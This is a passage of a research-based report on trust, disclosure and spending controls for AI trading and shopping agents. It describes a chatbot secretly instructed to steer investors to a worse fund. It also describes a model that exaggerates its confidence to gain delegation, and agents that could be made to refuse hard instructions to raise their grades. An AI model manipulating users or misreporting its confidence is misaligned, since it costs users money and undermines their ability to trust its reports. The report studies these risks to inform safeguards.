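In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without bonuses or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they weren't just more suspicious but had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

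| Puzzle | Solved without bonus or feedback | Solved with bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Still, these participants followed 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers, even after repeated evidence that it was unreliable. The gap between when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong barely shrank, from 38 points to 36. Participants improved most on the puzzle with no chatbot, which suggests that much of the improvement came from thinking harder in general. The bonus and the feedback always came together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

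A shopping agent's user gets roughly this kind of feedback when the parcel arrives, but a trading agent's user doesn't, because a good trade can lose money and a bad one can make it. Investors have much more than 20 cents at stake, which should make them more careful. But they can't work out whether a share will rise, however hard they try, whereas people can solve these puzzles in their heads if they make the effort.

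### Judging an adviser by its manner

People who can't judge the quality of advice may judge the adviser's manner instead. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a laboratory with 60 participants interested in investing. Each played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious person who wanted steady dividends.

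1. The chatbot interviewed the participant to find out what this investor wanted.
2. The participant discussed four companies with it, one at a time.
3. The participant ranked the four companies as investments and rated the adviser on a seven-point scale.
4. The participant repeated all of this with a second version of the adviser.

A financial expert had already ranked the companies for each investor. The outcome measure was the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

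For 29 participants, a personalized version of the adviser used what it had learned in the interview and a generic version did not. The correlation between participants' preferences and the companies' suitability averaged 0.31 with the personalized version and 0.11 with the generic one. When the interview had captured most of the investor's wishes, the personalized version reached 0.48, significantly better than the generic one. When the interview had failed, the correlation was −0.23, meaning participants tended to prefer the less suitable companies.

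Participants barely noticed the difference between the two versions. They gave both an average of 5.69 for competence and rated them about equally on understanding their needs. Of the seven ratings, only the one for providing financial knowledge was significantly higher for the personalized version.

The other 31 participants compared two versions of the agent with different personalities. Takayanagi and colleagues instructed one to be outgoing, agreeable and relaxed, and the other to be reserved, conscientious and anxious. The outgoing version used more positive words and tended to skip over a company's drawbacks. Participants were more willing to use it again (5.46 against 4.89), even though their rankings agreed less with the expert's (a correlation of 0.12 against 0.26).

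Takayanagi and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their conclusion that people may put more trust in an adviser that gives worse advice. They report no significance test for the difference in ranking quality between the adviser's two personalities, and with 31 people that difference could easily be chance. Participants said they felt more content relying on the outgoing version, but this difference was significant only among those whose interviews had gone well with both versions. The finding that participants' ratings did not follow the quality of the advice is more convincing, because it appeared where that quality differed most.

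The chatbot was also a small model that is now well out of date, and it misunderstood one type of investor about half the time. A current model would probably interview people better and so make fewer bad recommendations, but the remaining ones would be no easier to recognize.

A humanlike manner might affect what people say more than what they do with their money. Economists can use a trust game to measure the behavior. A player decides how much money to send to a partner, the experimenter multiplies that amount, and the partner decides how much to return. Takayanagi's participants risked nothing, so their higher ratings for a cheerful adviser don't show that they would have given it more money. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a pleasant conversation as evidence of skill, because a company can change an agent's tone with a few lines of text without changing how it trades.

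### Chatbots that promote the worse fund

An adviser may also have a reason to give bad advice. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment at the University of Bayreuth in which one of two funds would do worse than the other whatever the market did.

Investors first chose how much of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then picked one of two providers that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3%. An investor who puts in x units, pays a purchase fee of β and loses a share α at the end keeps

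(x − β)(1 − α)

multiplied by the growth of the index. For someone investing 45 units, that is 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 with Fund A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 with Fund B. For someone investing 100, it is 89.2 with Fund A and 91.2 with Fund B. The growth of the index is the same for both funds, so Fund A is always better for investments up to 66 units and Fund B is always better above that.

Some investors chose between two funds alone, and others first chatted with an adviser, either a chatbot or a person. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini and had a hidden instruction to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. When the researchers asked it neutrally, it found the better fund 99% of the time. The human adviser earned £2.50 if the investor picked a particular fund.

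Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The table gives the share who chose it after advice.

| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot provided by investor's bank | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant | 80% | 49% |
| Financial professional | 82% | 38% |

The same chatbot could prevent or cause many mistakes, depending on an instruction that investors never saw. It was clearly more persuasive than the ordinary participants. Its lead over the financial professionals was small, and it was uncertain because only 200 investors dealt with a professional.

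Investors in the second row were warned that the bank might benefit from their choice, and another participant did receive a bonus on the bank's behalf. The warning made no detectable difference, but it didn't say which fund would earn the bonus, and someone who knows only that an adviser may be biased can't tell which way to correct for it. A more specific warning might work better. Greubel and colleagues also cite a 2026 shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, in which chatbots led people to choose sponsored products more often and disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

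Most investors made little effort to question the advice. They most often sent the adviser one message, and few sent more than three. They had little reason to do more, since under the experiment's payment rules, choosing the worse fund cost an investor no more than about 9 pence on average. By the formula for the value of a check, even a minute spent comparing the fees would hardly have been worthwhile. In a real $50,000 account, giving up 2% of the final value would cost $1,000, so investors might well look harder.

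Knowing more beforehand may not protect people from bad advice. Investors for whom Fund B was better chose it 88% of the time without advice, but only about 48% of the time when the chatbot promoted Fund A. Greubel and colleagues see this as a sign that even investors who choose well alone are vulnerable. But few of these investors may have worked out which fund was better for them. Without advice, 72% of investors for whom Fund A was better also chose Fund B, perhaps because its management fee was lower. If investors were choosing the lower fee out of habit, a chatbot could easily persuade them to switch.

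Investors were slightly less satisfied with the chatbot when it promoted the worse fund, rating it 3.75 out of 5 compared with 4.08. Some apparently sensed that something was wrong, although most followed the advice anyway.

An agent with authority to trade and instructions to favor the more expensive fund could buy that fund without persuading anyone. The customer would see an ordinary index fund in the account, and the fee would reduce the balance a little every year without appearing as a loss.

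### Approval habits over time

These experiments each lasted a couple of hours at most, so they can't show how someone supervises the same agent over months. Brokers whose agents must ask before trading could learn this from their own records, but none appears to have published how often customers approve, change or reject proposals, or how those rates change with experience.

Coding agents are the closest comparison to agents that handle money, because programmers have used them for longer and also choose how closely to supervise them. Programmers can approve each step, or let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong. Someone who approves fewer steps individually but interrupts more often has changed how they supervise the agent and may be watching just as carefully, so counting approvals alone could wrongly suggest complacency.

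Even a clear decline in supervision among programmers would be weak evidence about investors. Programmers can run tests that catch many errors automatically, and they can usually restore the previous version of a file. Manual checks therefore add less and missed errors do little damage, so programmers may be right to stop reading every step. An investor has no test that reveals a bad trade and can't undo one at the original price. The effect of declining attention probably applies better to investors, since people are likely to read the fortieth similar request of the day less carefully whether it concerns code or shares.

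Approval rates are weak evidence of whether confirmation steps work as a safeguard. Suppose five of an agent's 1,000 proposals are wrong. A careful user who rejects those five has the same 99.5% approval rate as a careless user who rejects five at random. To tell them apart, a broker could slip a few faulty proposals, such as an order above the customer's own limit, into practice accounts and count how many customers approve them in their first week and again after six months.

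## Disclosures about performance, risk and confidence

Users who seldom check individual trades still see the platform's disclosures, such as a warning at sign-up, a return on the home screen or the agent's stated confidence. These are cheap to provide, and regulators tend to favor them, but they can change how much users trust agents without helping users tell a good agent from a bad one.

A good disclosure widens the gap between users' trust in good agents and their trust in bad ones. Suppose one agent carries out 98% of instructions correctly and another 85%, and a user believes both manage 95%. The user under-trusts the first by 3 percentage points and over-trusts the second by 10, an average error of 6.5 points. If a stern warning about AI lowers both estimates to 88%, the errors become 10 and 3 points, and the average is still 6.5. A disclosure that led the user to estimate 97% for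 the first agent and 87% for the second would cut the average error to 1.5 points.

Bayes' rule leads to the same test. If every agent carries the same message, a good agent is no more likely to carry it than a bad one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message is no evidence about any particular agent. It can still correct a belief about agents in general. If both agents in the example managed only 85%, the stern warning would cut the user's error from 10 points to 3. Blanket warnings are therefore most useful where nearly everyone trusts nearly every agent too much, which could well be true of trading skill.

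### What platforms tell their customers

Robinhood warns customers on the page advertising its agents that they could lose their entire investment and that AI-driven strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. Agents can misinterpret instructions, act on outdated information and behave unexpectedly. Robinhood adds that it doesn't supervise or audit third-party agents, and that customers are responsible for checking that theirs work as intended. Finder found similar disclaimers at three other brokers. Webull, for example, offers its tools "as is" and makes customers responsible for verifying every order before it goes out.

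These warnings are accurate, but they hardly vary with the agent. A Robinhood customer choosing between models can't tell from them which model follows instructions more reliably. An agent that moves spare cash into an index fund comes with the same general warning as one that trades on rumors. Robinhood's separate notice about options is a little more informative, because it covers a riskier activity and says that some strategies can lose more than the customer put in.

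No broker appears to have published a test of whether its warnings change how much customers deposit or how much checking they do. The legal purpose of the warnings is to assign losses to the customer, and they can do that even if nobody reads them.

Robinhood wrote a version of its *AI Agent Agreement* for employees who were testing its agent before release, so the public terms may differ. A tester who lets the agent trade alone, by turning off trade approvals or setting up an automation, accepts that they may not see the quotes, disclosures and confirmations that normally accompany a trade. This covers information "whether or not its display or delivery is required by law". The information stays available in the account, and the tester is responsible for looking it up.

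An automation can run as often as every minute, or 390 times in a normal trading day. Nobody would read 390 sets of disclosures, so it's hard to see what else Robinhood could do within the usual format. But this means customers see the least information when they rely on the agent the most. Disclosures designed for a person placing one order don't suit an agent that places many, and a summary of what the agent has done would probably be more useful.

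Robinhood could produce one, because under the same agreement it logs the testers' prompts, the agent's output and memory, and every action the agent takes. It also promises to notify testers if it switches to a different model provider, but it doesn't promise to tell them about a new model from the same provider.

### What regulators and lawmakers have asked for

American brokers answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the SEC oversees. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) came out a few months before the first broker products. It warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give, or harm investors by pursuing a badly designed goal. It also notes that long chains of reasoning can make an agent's actions hard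 to trace.

FINRA suggests that firms using generative AI consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. These suggestions are meant to help firms supervise their own software, and they don't include showing the records to customers. But customers also need the version history to judge how relevant an agent's past performance still is.

FINRA's next report, for 2027, goes further. Almazora (2026) writes in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA suggests safeguards including detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading or payment systems. The last suggestion seems to concern agents that firms run for their own purposes, since it would otherwise rule out the products that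 several brokers launched in 2026.

In a letter to SEC chairman Paul Atkins on 23 June 2026, members of Congress asked about customers' agents (Foster and Sherman, 2026). The letter contained 13 questions and set a deadline of 31 July. It names seven House Democrats, but a press release from Rep. Bill Foster's office (2026) lists an eighth, Brittany Pettersen, which explains why some reports count eight.

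In their letter, Foster and Sherman criticize the brokers' disclaimers for leaving it unclear whether the broker, the AI developer or the customer is legally responsible. They ask whether a broker is relieved of any of its duties when a customer chooses a third-party agent, and whether agents will have to disclose conflicts of interest. They also ask whether the SEC has required or recommended safeguards such as order limits and transaction logs. None of their 13 questions is about how a platform should present an agent's returns, although customers see that disclosure most often.

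*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on a personal blog (elmerdata.ai, 2026), reports that the SEC had published no reply by 13 August. None appears to have followed, which isn't very surprising, since the signers belong to the minority party and can't compel an answer. The post also reports that Atkins said in a May speech that regulated firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy. That leaves responsibility largely unclear when the broker supplies the account, another company supplies the model and the customer connects the two.

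### Warnings about past returns

American mutual funds that advertise their returns must include a version of the familiar warning that past performance doesn't guarantee future results. *Worthless Warnings?* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010) tested whether the warning works. According to CBS News' *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*, participants saw advertisements for funds that had outperformed, then said how likely they were to invest and what return they expected. Some advertisements had no disclaimer, and the others had one displayed with varying prominence.

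The standard disclaimer had no effect on either answer. A stronger disclaimer that high fund returns generally don't persist seemed to work much better. This makes sense because investors who think a winning fund has a 90% chance of winning again can agree that nothing is guaranteed and invest anyway, whereas the stronger disclaimer contradicts their estimate.

*Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) offers a similar explanation, based on seven experiments with fund advertisements. Investors understood the official disclosure but still expected the fund's strong performance to continue. If that is right, larger type or simpler wording won't help much.

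Mercer's participants saw only successful funds, so the experiment can't show whether the stronger disclaimer would help people distinguish good funds from bad. The disclaimer probably lowers expectations of all past winners alike. That is still an improvement for mutual funds, because few winners keep winning and most investors expect too much of them.

An experiment by Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton is a closer test, because one choice was objectively better. Participants repeatedly chose between mutual funds that charged different fees, and past returns didn't predict future ones. Among 400 experienced investors, those who saw a standard disclaimer picked the low-fee fund no more often than those who saw none. The standard disclaimer didn't help 596 people without investing experience either, but a "social" disclaimer that pointed out the benefits of low-fee funds moved their money towards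 the better fund. A general warning about risk can't be expected to do that. University of Leeds' *'Past performance' disclaimer does not lead to good investment decisions* reports similar experiments with about 1,600 American investors, and also concludes that the standard warning needs rewording.

Warnings attached to particular products can also affect what people do with real money. Mugerman, Steinberg and Wiener (2018), in *The Exclamation Mark of Cain*, studied a rule that made certain bond funds add an exclamation mark to their names as a sign of risk. Net flows into those funds fell significantly. The mark reduced inflows more than it increased outflows, so it seems to have influenced prospective buyers more than existing investors.

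The exclamation mark helped investors sort funds by risk, but not by quality. A broker could similarly mark agents that have permission to borrow or sell options, preferably on the screen where the customer adds money, though nobody appears to have tried this.

A stronger performance warning is harder to write for agents than for mutual funds. Research on mutual funds supports the claim that winners rarely keep winning, but trading agents are too new for equivalent figures to exist. For now, an accurate warning might be "Six months of returns can't show whether this agent has skill." By the argument above, this should work better than "no guarantee" because it contradicts the inference customers are likely to draw.

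### The period a return covers

A platform also influences trust through the period over which it shows returns. If returns are normally distributed, an account with an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20% loses money on about 49% of days, 45% of months and 34% of years. A customer who sees daily results will see far more losses than one who sees yearly results, even if both own the same portfolio.

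The difference matters if people dislike losses more than they like equal gains and judge their investments over short periods, a combination economists call myopic loss aversion. Gneezy and Potters tested this in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (1997) with a series of bets. Each bet had a one-in-three chance of winning 2.5 times the stake and a two-in-three chance of losing it. One group chose a stake and saw the result every round, while the other chose a stake for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

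A single bet loses money 67% of the time. One win more than covers two losses, so three equal bets lose money overall only if all three lose, which happens 30% of the time. The group with frequent feedback bet about half of its money on average, and the group with infrequent feedback bet about two-thirds. *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment* (Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters, 2003) found the same tendency when participants traded with each other. Prices of risky assets were higher when traders got less frequent feedback and had fewer chances to change their portfolios.

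In both experiments, people with infrequent feedback also had less freedom to act on it. An agent account that showed yearly returns but let the customer withdraw at any moment would reproduce only the infrequent feedback. *A Stress Test of Myopic Loss Aversion* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2024) notes that many studies have supported the finding, but recent evidence suggests it may be confined to highly artificial settings.

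The best evidence from real savings comes from Israel. Until late 2009, a government website showed savers the past month's return on every retirement fund. The regulator then banned funds from displaying returns for any period shorter than 12 months. *The Display of Information and Household Investment Behavior* (Shaton, 2017) compared an average of 347 retirement funds with 1,177 mutual funds, which had a different regulator and could still display shorter-term returns. The data cover the two years before and the two years after the change.

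The ban took no information away from savers, because they could still work out a fund's return for the latest month from its returns over two longer periods. If a fund had gained 10% over the latest 13 months and 12% over the first 12 of them, it returned 1.10/1.12 − 1, or −1.8%, in the last month. Few people would do this calculation, so the ban mainly changed what savers noticed.

Before the ban, savers moved money towards funds that had done well the previous month. Afterwards, this effect fell to about zero, and trading in retirement funds dropped by 30% relative to mutual funds. Savers also moved into riskier funds. For each standard deviation of extra volatility, monthly inflows rose by about 20% and outflows fell by about 10%.

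Ignoring a single month's return is an improvement, since it is almost no evidence of a manager's skill. The shift towards risk is harder to judge. Shaton roughly estimates that it could raise the retirement wealth of an average 30-year-old household by 10% to 20%, but doesn't claim that savers had chosen badly before. A display that made losses less visible would benefit long-term savers who held too few shares, but not customers of an agent that sells crash insurance.

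Savers became less responsive to 12-month returns as well, which suggests that they paid less attention to their funds altogether. This could be dangerous with an agent, because a customer who is too inattentive to react to a bad week would also miss a malfunction. A platform that hides short-term returns should therefore alert customers separately when an agent breaks an instruction.

Brokers couldn't copy the Israeli rule exactly yet. Robinhood's agent accounts are all less than a year old, so a ban on showing returns for periods under a year would leave their owners with no return figure to look at. Showing the return since the account opened is the closest substitute.

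### Confidence scores and explanations

Returns accumulate slowly, but an agent can state its confidence in every decision. If these statements are informative, they could help users choose which decisions to check.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, 2020) is an influential early study. Participants used a person's census details and a statistical model's prediction to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Those who saw how confident the model was in each prediction relied on the model more when its confidence was high than when it was low, as calibrated users should. In a second experiment, explanations showing how much each detail had contributed to the prediction did not noticeably improve calibration.

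The confidence scores passed the test but didn't make the final decisions more accurate. People and the model tended to find the same cases hard, so people who distrusted an uncertain prediction were unlikely to have a better one of their own. Investors are likely to have the same problem. Someone who learns that an agent is only 55% sure about a share can lower the stake or skip the trade, but probably can't make a better forecast.

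Language models can express doubt in ordinary sentences. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more questions right, mainly because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

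*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) found that users overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they came with the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, users judged accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

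An agent's stated confidence is useful only if it helps users tell which of its decisions are more likely to be right. Models can often estimate to some extent whether they know a fact, but an agent may have very little ability to predict whether a share will rise. An agent that gives every trade a 52% chance of success and is right 52% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user choose between trades. Confidence should be more useful for questions about the agent's conduct, such as whether an order matches the customer's instruction.

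Users may also not know what to do with a moderate figure. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists made better decisions when an AI assistant was certain, but failed to adjust their beliefs when it was uncertain. It also cites Biermann and colleagues, who found that people struggle to judge an algorithm's predictions before or after using it, and that explanations can make this worse.

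### When an agent gains by sounding sure

In all of those experiments, the researchers controlled the confidence statements. But an agent's developer may earn more if customers delegate more, which gives the agent a reason to exaggerate its confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyzes this incentive. The user is a mathematical model, not a person, that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and delegates whenever doing so benefits it. In the paper's experiments, a language model plays the agent.

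For each task, the agent privately learns whether its chance of success is high or low, then reports one or the other to the user. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic agent reports whatever will bring in the most fees. The user doesn't know which kind of agent they are dealing with or how capable it is, and sees a result only after delegating.

Suppose a finished task is worth $10. The user can always complete it with $4 of effort, keeping $6, or pay the agent $1 and risk failure. Delegating is worth 10p − 1 dollars, where p is the agent's chance of success, so it is better than doing the task oneself when p is above 70%. Suppose also the agent has a 90% chance of success on 60 tasks out of 100 and a 30% chance on the other 40.

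- With an honest agent, the user delegates the 60 promising tasks. Each is worth $8 instead of $6, an average gain of $1.20 across all 100 tasks.
- If the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and a strategic one always reports high confidence, the user hears "high" on an average of 80 tasks, of which 60 are promising. The chance of success after a high report falls to 75%. Delegating still pays, but the average gain falls to $0.40.
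- If the agent is 80% likely to be strategic, the chance of success after a high report is 69%. The user stops delegating, even on tasks where the agent would have succeeded 90% of the time.

Exaggeration leads users to trust some agents too much and others too little. Honest agents lose business because nobody can tell their high reports apart from a strategic agent's.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is never an equilibrium of their two-period game. If the user expected honesty, they would attribute a failure to bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation. Once the agent cares enough about immediate fees, its only best strategy is to always report high confidence. The agent can sometimes gain by understating its confidence instead, because a user who declines to delegate never sees it fail, but only if the user believes most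 agents are dishonest.

When the researchers gave the role to a language model, they told it its true chance of success, so exaggerated reports couldn't come from misjudging that chance. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It exaggerated less than the theory predicts in situations where exaggerating is always advantageous, apparently because it underestimated how willing the user was to delegate. On real tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy, the incentive also made its reports less accurate and less informative.

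Arghal and colleagues calculate that exaggeration in agents' reports would eliminate 68% of the gains from delegating. About 71% of that loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so even a user who understood the agent's strategy perfectly would lose about 48% of the gains. Warning users that agents may exaggerate can help them recover at most about 20% of the gains.

The model leaves out much of what happens in an agent account. Robinhood's customers don't pay their agent a fee per trade, and they can read its trade log. But an agent could learn to exaggerate without being designed to, if it is trained on users' approval and users approve of confident answers. Real users are also less careful than the modeled one. Shaw and Nave's participants, for example, followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers.

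Arghal's result is a strong reason to have someone other than the agent check its confidence. A platform could compare the agent's past confidence estimates with outcomes and show customers the comparison. Suppose a shopping agent said 40 times that it was 80% sure an order matched the instruction, and it was right 24 times. If the 80% estimate were accurate, the agent would do this badly less than 1% of the time. A display reading "Says 80%, right 60%" would probably be more useful to a customer than the agent's next estimate, though nobody has tested such a display for agents that handle money.

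### Showing the quality of the AI

Customers also have to choose an agent, often with little information about its quality. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American term for a bad used car. Buyers who can't tell good products from bad may avoid both. Erlei and colleagues built an experimental market to see how people choose AI systems under these conditions, and presented it at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in April 2026.

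Participants made decisions over ten rounds in three kinds of task, one of which was to spot fake hotel reviews. In each round they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Some of the ten were lemons. The researchers varied how many, and also what participants could see:

- With no disclosure, the systems looked identical.
- With partial disclosure, participants saw each system's accuracy score. A low score exposed a lemon, but some lemons had high scores.
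- With full disclosure, participants also saw a score for the quality of the system's data, which exposed the remaining lemons. The researchers tested this only in the market with the most lemons.

Without disclosure, people used AI too little when low-quality systems were rare and too much when such systems were common. They learned only slightly from experience, partly because the study's market was designed to be so large that one bad experience hardly helped them avoid the next bad system. A customer who keeps the same agent for months has a better chance to learn.

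Partial disclosure did not change how much people delegated overall, but they delegated less to lemons and more to better systems. This is close to ideal by the test used here, because people chose better between systems without trusting AI in general any more or less. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. It was smaller when most systems on the market were lemons, partly because people then used the scores less well.

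Even an incomplete score can greatly reduce a customer's chance of picking a lemon. If five of ten systems are lemons, a customer who picks at random has a 50% chance of getting one. If a score exposes three of the five, the customer can pick from the other seven, two of which are lemons, and the chance falls to 29%.

When quality was fully disclosed, people avoided low-quality systems but still delegated too little. They delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned about 20% less than if they had delegated everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest risk aversion as one reason. Some people may also have preferred to do the task themselves, as many did in the earlier experiments on delegation.

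Every system in this experiment had a true score, whereas companies that sell AI can choose to publish only the benchmarks on which they do well. Erlei and colleagues point to other markets where compulsory disclosure helped, such as restaurants, where hygiene grades shifted customers towards cleaner establishments. They also note that public ratings of health care providers led some providers to select their patients. A trading platform that graded agents on how often they obeyed instructions could have a similar problem, because a developer could raise an agent's grade by making it refuse difficult instructions.

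Trading agents have no equivalent of an accuracy score, because it takes so long to judge skill from returns. A single quality score that combined skill with obedience could make the evidence of skill look much stronger than it is.

### One account, two screens

Suppose a customer put $2,000 into an agent account on 1 June 2026, told the agent to spend no more than $200 on any one trade, and has added nothing since. At the end of October the account held $1,950, and at the end of November it holds $2,067. The home screen shows one figure:

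**November: +6.0% (+$117)**

The figure is correct, and a customer who sees only that figure might reasonably want to add money. The table shows a fuller screen for the same account, with the evidence for displaying each item. All the account figures are invented.

| Item | What the customer sees | Evidence for displaying it |
|---|---|---|
| Return since opening | +3.4% (+$67) | Tested in part: Shaton's retirement savers stopped chasing one-month returns |
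| Index fund over the same period | +5.0% (+$100) | Inferred |
| Costs paid outside the account | $48 for data and AI subscriptions | Tested in part: pointing out the benefits of low fees improved fund choices |
| Worst drawdown | −20% (from $2,180 to $1,744) | Inferred, though a simpler risk label changed bond fund flows |
| Likely range over the next year | −34% to +48% | Tested in part: related displays changed risk-taking, with mixed results |
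| Breaches of instructions | 1 in 64 trades: a $350 order in October | Inferred |
| Model changes | New model since 2 November | Inferred |

The agent made money, but $33 less than an index fund would have. Subscriptions cost another $48 that the balance doesn't show, which brings the shortfall to $81. The German students who learned to use a good algorithm saw a similar comparison after every round, though the effect of the comparison is unproven.

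The drawdown and the range help the customer decide how much money to leave with the agent. Assuming an average return of 7% a year and a volatility of 25%, the $2,067 would end up within the range, about $1,360 to $3,060, in nine outcomes out of ten. Shaton cites laboratory work by Benartzi and Thaler in which people became more willing to take risks when they saw the distribution of long-run outcomes, but also a field experiment by Beshears and colleagues that found no such effect. A range calculated from six calm months could be far too narrow, so a platform should tell customers that the range may miss rare crashes.

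A disclosure that reports a breach should also give the total number of trades. Under the assumptions used earlier, one breach alone raises the chance that the agent is unreliable from 5% to 72%, but the 63 trades that followed instructions bring it back down to about 10%. Users would be too alarmed by a screen that showed only "1 breach", and not alarmed enough if the screen left the breach out because the order made a profit.

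The last row changes how to read the others, because the old model was responsible for the drawdown and the breach, while nearly all of November's gain came under the new one. That 6% gain doesn't show that the new model is better, since a volatility of 25% a year means a typical month swings by about 7%. The customer has one month of returns from the new model and can't yet tell whether it will stay within the $200 limit in the conditions where the old one exceeded it.

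The fuller screen leaves out the agent's own confidence, because nobody has checked it against results. It also leaves out the agent's explanation of its November trades, which could easily make the gain look more like skill.

No one appears to have tested this combination on people who use AI agents. A platform could test it with practice accounts by randomly assigning each customer a sound or faulty agent and the short or full screen. If customers who saw the short screen delegated $1,000 to either agent, while those who saw the full screen delegated $1,100 to the sound agent and $400 to the faulty one, the extra information would have improved calibration. If those who saw the full screen delegated $600 to either agent, the extra information would have worked only as a general warning.

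Such a test should also record which rows people read. Erlei and colleagues note that extra information can fail to help when users misread it or have too much to take in. Seven rows may be more than most customers want on a home screen. Customers need to make a decision soon after a breach or a model change, but they may not open the app for weeks while the agent trades, so those two disclosures probably belong in a message.

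## Spending limits, approvals and the power to intervene

By the time a user gets a message that the agent has broken an instruction, the order has usually gone through. Controls take effect earlier, and they protect users who misjudge how much to trust the agent. The shopping agent described earlier, which saves $5 worth of time per purchase but costs $60 per mistake, was worth using only if it got fewer than one order in twelve wrong. A card limit that keeps the cost of a mistake to $30 raises that threshold to one in six. A user who believes the agent rarely errs, when it actually gets 15% of orders wrong, would then gain an average of 50 cents per purchase instead of losing $4.

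### What each control bounds

| Control | Loss it bounds | Loss it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate funded account | Money kept elsewhere | The whole balance and any top-ups, or more if the agent may borrow or sell options |
| Cap per trade | The size of one mistaken order | Any number of orders within the cap |
| Daily cap | New spending in one day | Losses that build up over weeks |
| Confirmation before execution | Orders the user recognizes as wrong | Orders approved without reading, and trades the agent fails to propose |
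| Alert | How long a problem continues once the user responds | Everything lost before then |
| Pause | New orders | Shares already held and payments already sent |

Apart from the separate account, these controls restrict only the agent's future actions and don't limit losses on what it already holds. An agent with $700 in one company can lose half of it without placing another order.

Confirmation protects users only while they are attentive, and their attention is likely to fade as approving becomes a habit. Pausing an agent stops it from selling as well as buying, so someone who pauses it in a falling market has to decide when to sell. Frequent pausing may also lower returns. The Chinese lenders who kept switching their robo-adviser on and off earned less, though poor returns may have prompted the switching.

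### A $1,000 account with a $100 cap

Suppose a user puts $1,000 into a separate account, caps each trade at $100 and sets no daily cap. The agent can lose most of the money over a series of trades without exceeding the cap, though the user could easily assume that at most $100 is at risk.

An agent limited to $100 per order can still lose most of a $1,000 account by making the same bet repeatedly. If it spends the whole account on one company's shares in ten orders and the shares fall 70%, the user loses $700. If the ten orders buy options that expire worthless, the user loses everything.

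Trading costs can do as much damage. Suppose the agent keeps buying and reselling $100 of a thinly traded share whose price never moves. Each round trip costs $2 because buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive. At one order a minute, the agent makes 195 round trips in a trading day and loses $390. Two hours into the third day, the account is down $900. An alert for large losses on individual trades would never go off, because each round trip loses only $2.

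With a daily cap of $200 on purchases, the agent could make only two round trips a day and would take 225 trading days to lose $900. The cap does much less to prevent a concentrated bet, because the agent can still put the whole $1,000 into one company within five days. The user's exposure to new mistakes is the daily cap multiplied by the number of trading days between checks, so someone who checks weekly and wants at most $300 of new purchases between checks needs a cap of $60 a day.

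An alert can also catch the repeated trading. Suppose the user has no daily cap but gets an alert once the account has fallen by $100. If they read it three trading hours later, the agent will have made another 90 round trips, costing $180 more. An automatic pause at the $100 mark would have saved that $180, though it couldn't have prevented a loss from a share that dropped overnight.

### How a little control raises uptake

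Besides limiting losses, control makes people more willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict how high school students had ranked on a math test. Participants could base their pay on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model. This rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

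The amount of control hardly mattered. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to either 5 or 10 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2. Even the 2-percentile limit raised uptake by 21 percentage points over no control. People in that group moved the forecasts by an average of 1.3 percentiles, which makes little difference to a model that misses by 17.5.

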